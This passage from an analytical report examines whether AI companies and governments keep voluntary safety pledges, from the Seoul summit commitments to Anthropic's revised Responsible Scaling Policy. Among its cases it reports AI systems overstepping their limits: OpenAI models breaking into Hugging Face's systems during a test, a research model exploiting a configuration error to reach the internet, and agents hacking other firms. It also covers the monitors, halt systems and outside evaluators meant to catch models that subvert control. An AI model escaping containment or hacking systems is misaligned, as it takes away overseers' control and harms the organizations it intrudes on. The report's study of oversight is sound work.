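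The simplest explanation for the delay is that Google, in a close race with OpenAI, wanted to release the model quickly and expected to lose little by publishing the report later. Fading pressure probably didn't cause it, since journalists began asking about the missing report within days. The criticism may have sped up the full report, though Google had said from the start that one would come.

### Paris and New Delhi

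The Paris summit in February 2025 was supposed to be the deadline for the Seoul promises, but the French hosts had shifted its focus to investment, jobs and public access to AI. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement supporting open, inclusive, safe and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined.

JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain gave nearly the opposite reason for not signing: the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not do enough about national security. By its own account, Britain resembled the governments that Simmons called "false negatives", which agree with a treaty's aims but don't join. Critics suspected that Britain mainly wanted to avoid a disagreement with the new American administration.

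The Paris statement contained almost no specific duties, so it would be hard for any signatory to break. The summit also produced a few projects whose progress can be checked, such as Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest that started with $400 million in promised funding. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security. The institute kept testing powerful models, so its work changed less than one might assume from the new name.

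India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both refused to sign in Paris. This was not much of a reversal, because the declaration was voluntary and dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI. The United States could sign it without accepting global governance of AI, which Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government totally rejected.

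A group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made two further promises in New Delhi. They would share aggregated data on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs, and they would improve tests of how well their models work in different languages and cultures. Neither promise would require a company to hold back a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic could keep much of the first by carrying on as before, since both had published research in 2025 on how people use their products.

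Between the Seoul and New Delhi summits, the promises became easier to accept and keep, so the number of countries that sign a declaration is a poor measure of progress. By Downs and colleagues' standard, the New Delhi declaration could have an excellent compliance record without changing what anyone does.

### How well governments keep other summit promises

To judge whether AI pledges are broken unusually often, we need to know how often summit promises are kept in general. The longest record comes from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which has tracked for decades the promises made by the G7, a club of seven large democracies and the European Union.

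After each summit, the group's researchers pick out the commitments in the official documents and choose a sample that reflects the main subjects. They write guidelines for what would count as keeping each one. Student analysts then look for public evidence of what each member did before the next summit, and score it as follows:

- +1 if the member fully or almost fully complied.
- 0 if it complied partly, or if its work was still in progress.
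- −1 if it did nothing or acted against the commitment.

The group converts an average score to a percentage by adding one and dividing by two. For example, if five of the eight members scored +1, two scored 0 and one scored −1, the average would be +0.5, or 75%.

G7 members have averaged roughly 75% compliance with their summit promises over the years. That is surprisingly high for promises no one can enforce, but the scoring is generous. A government that half-fulfils every promise gets 50%, and the analysts mostly check whether it acted, not whether the action worked. Governments also write these promises themselves and can avoid making ones they don't expect to keep.

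This figure isn't directly comparable with the companies' 52%, because Wang and colleagues used a different method. But their results can be rescored roughly as the G7's are, with full credit where a company met every indicator for a commitment, half credit where it met some, and no credit where it met none. Of the 128 combinations of company and commitment, 23 then count as full compliance, 74 as partial and 31 as none. The resulting score is (23 + 74/2)/128, or about 47%.

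The companies seem to have done considerably worse than G7 governments usually do. Part of the gap comes from the evidence, since governments routinely publish laws and budgets, while Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed themselves, not leaks or news reports. But G7 governments also missed about a quarter of the possible credit, even though nobody forced them to make most of their promises. So when companies break promises that officials asked for, pressure may not explain all the failures.

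### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The latest promises followed much stronger pressure. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Communities across the United States were also fighting new data centers, a problem for Republicans before the 3 November elections, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord.

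Under the accord, each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, so that they don't hack into systems or help with dangerous weapons;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an outside auditor that checks them independently;
- an independent committee of its board that receives the auditors' reports.

Industry helped shape this text. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about the idea at a White House state dinner the week before, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He then drafted the accord himself, according to reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign.

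That history fits Maxwell and colleagues' theory, in which companies restrain themselves just enough to avoid a stricter law. Trump was not threatening one, having promised the same day not to support "guardrails", but the accord itself said that it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time, and state legislatures were already doing so. Little in the promises was entirely new. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to.

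Outside audits could make the accord more demanding than its origins suggest, because California and New York left them out of their final laws. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. The nuclear industry's program after Three Mile Island had that kind of support, unlike the chemical industry's Responsible Care program.

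The accord had no deadlines at first. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force to oversee AI, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force took its first action in response to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October, it had adopted a charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

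On 3 December the task force met the six companies and set dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five steps:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that models are safe | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
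| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The meeting took place a month after the elections. If the administration had wanted the accord only to reassure voters, it could have let it lapse. Instead it set deadlines, which is some evidence that interest did not fade quickly. But Democrats were about to take control of Congress, which gave the companies a new reason to show that they could regulate themselves.

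It is too early to judge the accord, because none of its deadlines had passed by 5 December 2026. The first three steps should be fairly easy to check if the companies announce what they have done. The last two are vaguer. The companies can set their own minimum standards, and the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that they "will aim to" hold the board meeting by the end of January. There is also no date by which the auditors must finish their work, so a company that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December will have met its deadline even if the audit takes years.

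## AI company pledges made after protests and scandals

Employees, protesters and journalists have also pressured AI companies into making promises. In five such cases since 2018, the public record is detailed enough to trace the promise from the event that prompted it to its outcome.

### Google's promise not to build weapons

Google employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Their petition asked the company to cancel the project and adopt a clear policy against ever building "warfare technology". Days before it published its principles, Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract, according to CBS News.

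Google promised less than the petition asked for. It ruled out weapons and other technology made or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Maven's software spotted vehicles in drone footage, which doesn't injure anyone by itself, so Google could arguably have kept working on it under this rule. The company called its principles "concrete standards" but also said it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned.

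The promise seems to have cost Google potential revenue at first. In October 2018 the company dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required certifications, so it might not have won anyway. In December 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion. This didn't openly break the promise, because Google had said from the start that it would keep working with the military, and cloud computing is not a weapon. But the company now had a large military customer that might want more from it.

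On 4 February 2025, Google removed its whole list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had been in place for six years and eight months. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles include commitments to human oversight and respect for international law, but they don't rule out weapons. By mid-2026, Google was one of several companies seeking defense partnerships, according to the Future of Life Institute.

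Google's employees had probably lost much of their influence by then. In April 2024, when some of them held sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract. It had also announced 12,000 job cuts in 2023, so a threat to resign may have worried managers less than in 2018. This fits the idea that forced promises fail when the pressure fades, since the promise became easier to abandon before Google abandoned it.

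### Limits on face recognition

On 25 May 2020, a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, and protests against police racism spread across the United States. Researchers had already found that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Over four days in June, three large companies limited their sales of face recognition.

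| Company | Date | Promise | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 8 June 2020 | To stop offering "general purpose" face recognition | Nothing stated |
| Amazon | 10 June 2020 | To stop police from using its face recognition | The end of one year |
| Microsoft | 11 June 2020 | Not to sell face recognition to US police departments | A national law grounded in human rights |

Amazon, Microsoft and IBM made their promises after the same protests but had different histories with face recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union had been asking Amazon to stop selling it to police since 2018, and Amazon had refused for two years, so its promise was probably due almost entirely to the protests. Microsoft had called for regulation in 2018 and said in 2019 that it had turned down a sale to a California police agency, so it might well have set some limit without the protests. IBM earned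 little from face recognition and had a business reason to leave the market.

In May 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium "until further notice", although the wording of the original pledges suggested that Amazon's would end that June and IBM's would last longest. Amazon had said that a year might give Congress time to pass rules, and Congress hadn't passed any. Amazon could have let the moratorium expire without breaking its word, so the extension is a good sign of durability. Public attention may have helped, though, because a jury had convicted Floyd's killer only four weeks earlier.

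In January 2024 a government inventory showed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service. Amazon replied that its moratorium was still in force. The moratorium covered only police use of Rekognition's face-comparison feature in criminal investigations, and Rekognition can also look for objects such as weapons.

IBM signed a contract worth about £55 million with the British government in 2023 for a biometrics platform that included face matching. The company had promised in 2020 to stop offering "general purpose" facial recognition, and it argued that the contract was consistent with this promise because the system was not general-purpose. The phrase worked much like an escape clause, though few people would have read it as one in 2020.

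Microsoft broadened its promise somewhat in May 2024, when it also barred US police departments from using OpenAI's models for face recognition through its Azure OpenAI service. Its original promise had no end date. It was to last until Congress acted, which Microsoft could not bring about alone and outsiders could easily check.

All three companies gave up little by making these promises, because they could still sell face recognition to most other customers or, in IBM's case, build specialized systems. Police departments could still buy the technology from specialist companies such as Clearview AI, so the promises may have affected which companies supplied the police more than how the police used face recognition.

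### Grok's image restrictions

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Nolan (2026) reports that researchers found it was producing thousands of nonconsensual sexualized images an hour. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers. Campaigners objected that this did nothing to stop the harm. Quartz reports that they pressed Apple and Google to act against the apps, and that US senators made similar demands.

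On 14 January, the social network X, which hosts Grok and which Musk also controls, made a stronger promise to stop the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for paying subscribers (The Washington Times, 2026). X also blocked some requests entirely in places where the images were illegal. TechSpot reports that X introduced the block in Britain to comply with a law against nonconsensual deepfakes.

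X's promise covered only the Grok account, which posts publicly on X. People could also use Grok privately through its own app and website, where independent tests found poor safeguards. In the fullest test, nine Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves in ordinary clothes and asked Grok to undress them or put them in provocative poses. Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, according to dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*.

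When Reuters tried again on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67%, down from 82% earlier. The drop could be chance. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused similar requests, so xAI could have built a better safeguard. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that the public account was no longer producing as many of these images, but the private chatbot still complied after reporters warned it that the subjects were vulnerable or that the pictures would humiliate them.

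X had fixed the part that everyone could see, which is what Kelman's theory predicts when someone merely complies. Fixing one public account quickly may also have been easier than fixing the whole system, but xAI didn't offer that explanation and answered detailed questions from Reuters with the words "Legacy Media Lies".

Even so, the restrictions led Malaysia and the Philippines to lift their blocks on Grok, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, called X's announcement "a welcome development", according to LexisNexis. Ofcom kept its investigation open, and the European Commission announced another on 26 January. A full restriction would have cost xAI more, as the company offered a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content and used looser rules to distinguish Grok from its rivals. In the European Union, the ban on nudification apps now applies, so the matter no longer depends on the company's promise.

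### OpenAI's promise of nonprofit control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. From 2019 the nonprofit controlled a for-profit company whose investors could earn only a limited return. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control and turning the company into a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social mission. Former employees, academics and dozens of California charities and labor groups asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. Both officials oversee charities in their states and could have gone to court to protect the nonprofit's assets.

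On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control and become a large shareholder in the new corporation. The company said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. It had published the opposite plan four months earlier, so pressure almost certainly produced the promise.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. It received about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. A safety committee of the foundation's board can stop a model's release. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI agreed to these terms with the attorneys general and must notify them before making major changes.

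OpenAI therefore did what it had formally promised, but the foundation may have less control in practice than these powers suggest. Nearly the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, so the foundation's directors would mostly be overseeing themselves. Delaware's attorney general required only that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, not serve on the corporation's board.

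Keeping the promise was also a smaller sacrifice than it first appeared, because OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control but still got most of the financial change it wanted. Investors mainly wanted an ordinary claim on future profits, and the restructuring gave them one by removing the limit on their returns. Under the old arrangement, profits above that limit would have gone to the nonprofit.

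The arrangement has not yet faced an obvious public conflict between OpenAI's mission and its shareholders' interests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was preparing for a stock-market listing in August 2026, and such a conflict could follow. But OpenAI can't rewrite these terms overnight, as it could an ordinary policy, because it must notify two officials who may have grounds to sue.

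### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 Hugging Face reported a security incident. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI said its own models had caused it during a test, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. No rule required OpenAI to disclose this, but silence would have been risky once Hugging Face was investigating. Fortune (2026) describes heavy pressure on OpenAI from security researchers and executives to explain what had happened.

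OpenAI first responded by stopping its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for doing well on tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were behaving as intended.

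The break-in was only one reason for these steps. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's existing safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, already required safeguards during the development of any model at that level. OpenAI would therefore have had to act on Astra even if nobody outside the company had heard of the break-in, so the August measures partly fulfilled an older commitment.

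OpenAI also had to consider its staff, since several senior people who worked on safety had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave without a pause. But pausing risked losing ground to Anthropic, its closest rival, which had said days earlier that it didn't need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. OpenAI was willing to take that risk, which suggests that it was alarmed, or at least that it feared losing more researchers.

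The September pause is better evidence of the company's own alarm. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors detected this, and the company stopped the training run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and retested the system, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Few people outside OpenAI can have known about the incident before the company reported it, so public outcry over it can't have caused the pause. But after July, OpenAI had strong reason to fear the reaction if it handled a second escape badly.

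The pause ended on 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training its most advanced models. It also kept and extended the monitoring it had introduced over the summer, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. By November it had a system that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to halt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Models and their safeguards had to pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI said it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

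Safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, are a looser commitment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". The September incident had already exposed a weakness in the method. OpenAI admitted that its safety case for the training run involved had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

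### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Of all these measures, the promise of access for outside evaluators owes the most to pressure, though much of that pressure came from a competitor. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, explains that Altman was responding to a similar pledge by Anthropic. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that public worry about the break-in was also high at the time.

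On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, and several of the terms fell well short of what Altman had promised:

- A team of six from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of how its models behave.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and preliminarily agreed to test the company's monitors.
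- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, which might show what employees were worried about. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them. OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

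Apollo Research has some useful protections as an assessor of OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings merely because they are unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say publicly if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its limits as essential to the arrangement.

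OpenAI described the assessments as part of keeping its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible, but notes that the company didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. He also writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. That is true legally, but a rival's example and an alarmed public are still pressure. California's lawsuit, filed on the day of the announcement, can't have prompted the agreements. Transluce's post *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated 13 November.

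| OpenAI's measure | Planned duration | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| August pause in some training | Two weeks | Over |
| September pause for its most capable models | Until OpenAI had fixed and tested the gap | Ended 1 October |
| No live internet access in frontier training | No end date | In force on 18 November |
| Monitoring and the power to halt models | No end date | In force on 18 November |
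| Safety reviews before staff use and release | No end date | In force on 18 November |
| Full safety cases | No deadline | A goal, with early guidelines |
| Outside assessors | Six weeks and four months for two of the pilots | Agreed in November |

OpenAI had said from the start that the two pauses were temporary, so ending them was not a rollback. Of the measures that remain, containment and monitoring seem most likely to last. OpenAI has already paid to build them, has engineers who run them and could face more lawsuits if another model escapes. The assessors' role depends more on continued outside interest, because OpenAI has to decide whether to renew the pilots, perhaps when fewer people are thinking about Hugging Face.

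OpenAI gave a different reason for its change of attitude. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, announced the company's support for four California bills, some of which it had not endorsed before, and attributed the change to a recent jump in its models' abilities. He didn't mention Hugging Face by name, but he did ask for a law requiring companies to notify any organization whose systems their models had broken into. The break-in was itself evidence of that jump, so it is hard to separate the company's alarm from the public's.

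### Why some pledges lasted longer

Google's promise is the only one of these older pledges that the company openly withdrew, but it lasted longer than the others have so far. If the face-recognition limits of June 2020 are all still in force in December 2026, they have lasted about two months less than Google's promise did. OpenAI's promise about its nonprofit is only nineteen months old.

The pledges that have lasted required companies to give up little valuable business. Police departments were a small part of the market for Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, and OpenAI's investors got most of what they wanted while the nonprofit kept formal control. Google's promise became more expensive to keep as the military wanted more AI. Enforcement also helped in OpenAI's case, where the attorneys general have a role similar to the unions' in the Bangladesh factory agreement, while no outsider had comparable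 rights over Google's principles.

But Google may have meant its promise in 2018 and abandoned it because the world changed. Russia invaded Ukraine, both sides used AI in drones, and American officials came to see AI as central to competition with China. The strongest evidence for this explanation is the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. No staff revolt on the scale of the Maven protests had produced those bans. OpenAI removed its general ban in January 2024, a year before Google dropped its promise, so in that comparison the promise made under pressure lasted longer.

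Changed circumstances can't fully explain why these pledges failed. Grok's safeguards were already failing in the week that X announced them, before markets or security threats could have changed. Google began rebuilding its military business before the Ukraine war, by pursuing the Pentagon's new cloud contract in 2021. Companies facing the same threats also didn't have to drop every limit. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons after it began seeking military work, whereas Google removed its whole list of limits.

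## AI company pledges made on the company's own initiative

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented AI pledge that a company made without a scandal or official demand prompting it. Anthropic publishes every version with a list of changes, and the employee who led the largest revision has explained his reasons at length. We can follow in some detail how a company came to drop a promise it had apparently believed in.

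### How the policy changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last version to contain the pause pledge. It describes the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe, unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The table lists the main changes since 2023, based on the changelog in version 3.4 of the policy (2026) and the comparison by Williams and Freund.

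| Version | What became looser | What became stricter or was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive without help no longer triggers ASL-3 automatically; less frequent testing; a broader escape clause | A threshold for models that speed up AI research; internal reports on abilities and safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define each level's tests one level ahead | A threshold for helping state weapons programs |
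| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No pause pledge; no required safeguards for higher levels | Risk Reports, a public roadmap and some outside review |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Nothing major | A statement that Anthropic may pause in other cases too |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | A trust that helps choose the board can request outside review and approve the reviewers |
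| 3.3, May 2026 | The threshold for new biological weapons requires a model that can replace a rare specialist, not just help a team | The same threshold covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, not only far worse ones |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, not to all staff with regular clearance | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a report |

Before 2026, Anthropic mostly loosened the requirements it found awkward, though each change had a reasonable explanation. For example, it dropped a rule that tests be defined one level ahead, saying this was needlessly complicated because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. But two months later, it activated ASL-3 with the next level still largely undefined. Since February 2026, it has loosened some requirements and tightened others.

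Besides the pause pledge, version 3.0 dropped other promises about more capable models. The old policy would have required security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the most dangerous models. Anthropic now only recommends such security for the whole industry. It also dropped a promise that, once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, it would make an "affirmative case" that the risks were acceptable. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and it still promises to maintain ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do.

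Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) put three things in their place:

- Risk Reports, which the company must publish every three to six months, and which must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic calls public goals, "not hard commitments".
- Outside review of a Risk Report, which Anthropic must arrange if its models could dramatically speed up research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk.

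Anthropic can still change the policy easily. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so critics may have no time to object beforehand.

### Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pledge

When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it gave three main reasons, one of which was that its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

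Another reason Anthropic gave was that governments had been slow to act and policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth. It also said that some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, citing a report by the research organization RAND. The report concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

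Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

The evidence that thresholds are ambiguous has since become stronger. One threshold is crossed when AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report to calculate that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. It seems unreasonable to expect a company to stop all training at 2.00 but carry on at 1.97.

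An ambiguous threshold is a reason to define it better, or to pause when in doubt. Anthropic had already taken the cautious option once, when it activated ASL-3 without proof that its model needed it. The likely burden of meeting the next level is therefore a much better explanation than ambiguity alone for why Anthropic dropped the pledge.

### Holden Karnofsky's defense

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and is married to its president, so he has a personal stake. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he had pushed for the change for about a year and is "affirmatively excited" about it.

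He says a voluntary pause was never a central goal. His goals were close to those in Anthropic's own account, and he also wanted companies to try out practices that laws could later require. METR's original 2023 proposal already suggested that a company might continue if its rivals were rushing ahead, but the company was then supposed to tell its staff, board and government openly that its work was no longer safe.

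Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well when its goal was difficult but achievable. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to build classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) and get many departments to cooperate in running them. He believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy.

Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the ASL-4 thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build defenses against state-backed attackers in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He says this distorted the company's judgment, because employees who assessed a model had a reason not to declare it dangerous: they knew that doing so could cause the company enormous harm.

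This last argument matters most because it would apply to any strict pledge that a company enforces on itself. The more a company must give up when it finds a danger, the more it gains by not finding one. An outside body that decided whether a model had crossed a threshold would have less reason to overlook a danger. Karnofsky's argument therefore supports giving that decision to an outside body at least as well as it supports removing the pledge.

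He also says the revision wasn't a response to any recent realization that regulation was unlikely. The official announcement put more emphasis on slow government action. The two accounts are compatible, but their difference in emphasis makes it harder to say what would have kept the pledge in place.

### Whether the pledge ever bound the company

Critics replied that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever a pause becomes unattractive. One recalled being told more than a dozen times by Anthropic employees that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the revision broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

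Karnofsky accepts part of this criticism. He writes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" (making a commitment it could not later back out of, as Schelling recommended), and that the company is responsible for that impression. But he says Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that people should judge each revision on its merits. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but he doesn't think every policy should be hard to change.

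Under this standard, Anthropic's own leaders decide which reasons are good. So even if the pledge was sincere, it gave people very little protection from those leaders' future judgment.

Still, the pledge appears to have bound Anthropic, but only up to a certain cost. If Karnofsky is right about the classifiers, it made the company do expensive work that it would otherwise have neglected. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the new version but came to view it more favorably. They thought the roadmap and Risk Reports made the company more transparent, and they preferred an honest, weaker policy to a strict one that Anthropic would not follow.

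Under Kelman's theory, a sincere company may rewrite its promise because it thinks other methods will work better. But the theory of time inconsistency fits just as well, since Anthropic had already gained recruits and goodwill from the pledge and would soon have had to give something up to keep it. Karnofsky's account doesn't show which explanation is right, because a company in either position would probably say the same things.

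### Whether Anthropic delivered the replacements

Anthropic published a Risk Report with the new policy in February 2026 and another in August. The August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models as well as released ones. It lists ways the company could be wrong, such as underestimating its models' ability to act covertly.

In October, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human wishes. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would have detected a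 higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

At the time of the August report, Anthropic had not concluded that its models had reached the level at which outside review is compulsory. Unless the trust had asked for a review, the company was therefore allowing one before it had to, which is good follow-through on transparency. But METR's criticism had no automatic consequence, because Anthropic does not have to stop anything after a bad review.

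In September, Amodei also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic kept that promise in about five weeks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff members had such access, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. Other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. Anthropic kept its promise more fully than OpenAI later kept a similar one.

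Anthropic also met one of its roadmap goals early. The goal was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months before the target date. In February the company had described its confidence in reaching the goal as moderate, so it was probably not trivial. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

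This is a respectable record for nine months, but it consists of publishing and testing, which rarely cost a company much revenue.

### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, although Anthropic had said it would soon publish more about the trend.

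Anthropic also became more candid as it revised the filing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a major acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. A company can be sued for misleading investors, so securities law may have prompted these admissions as much as the safety policy did.

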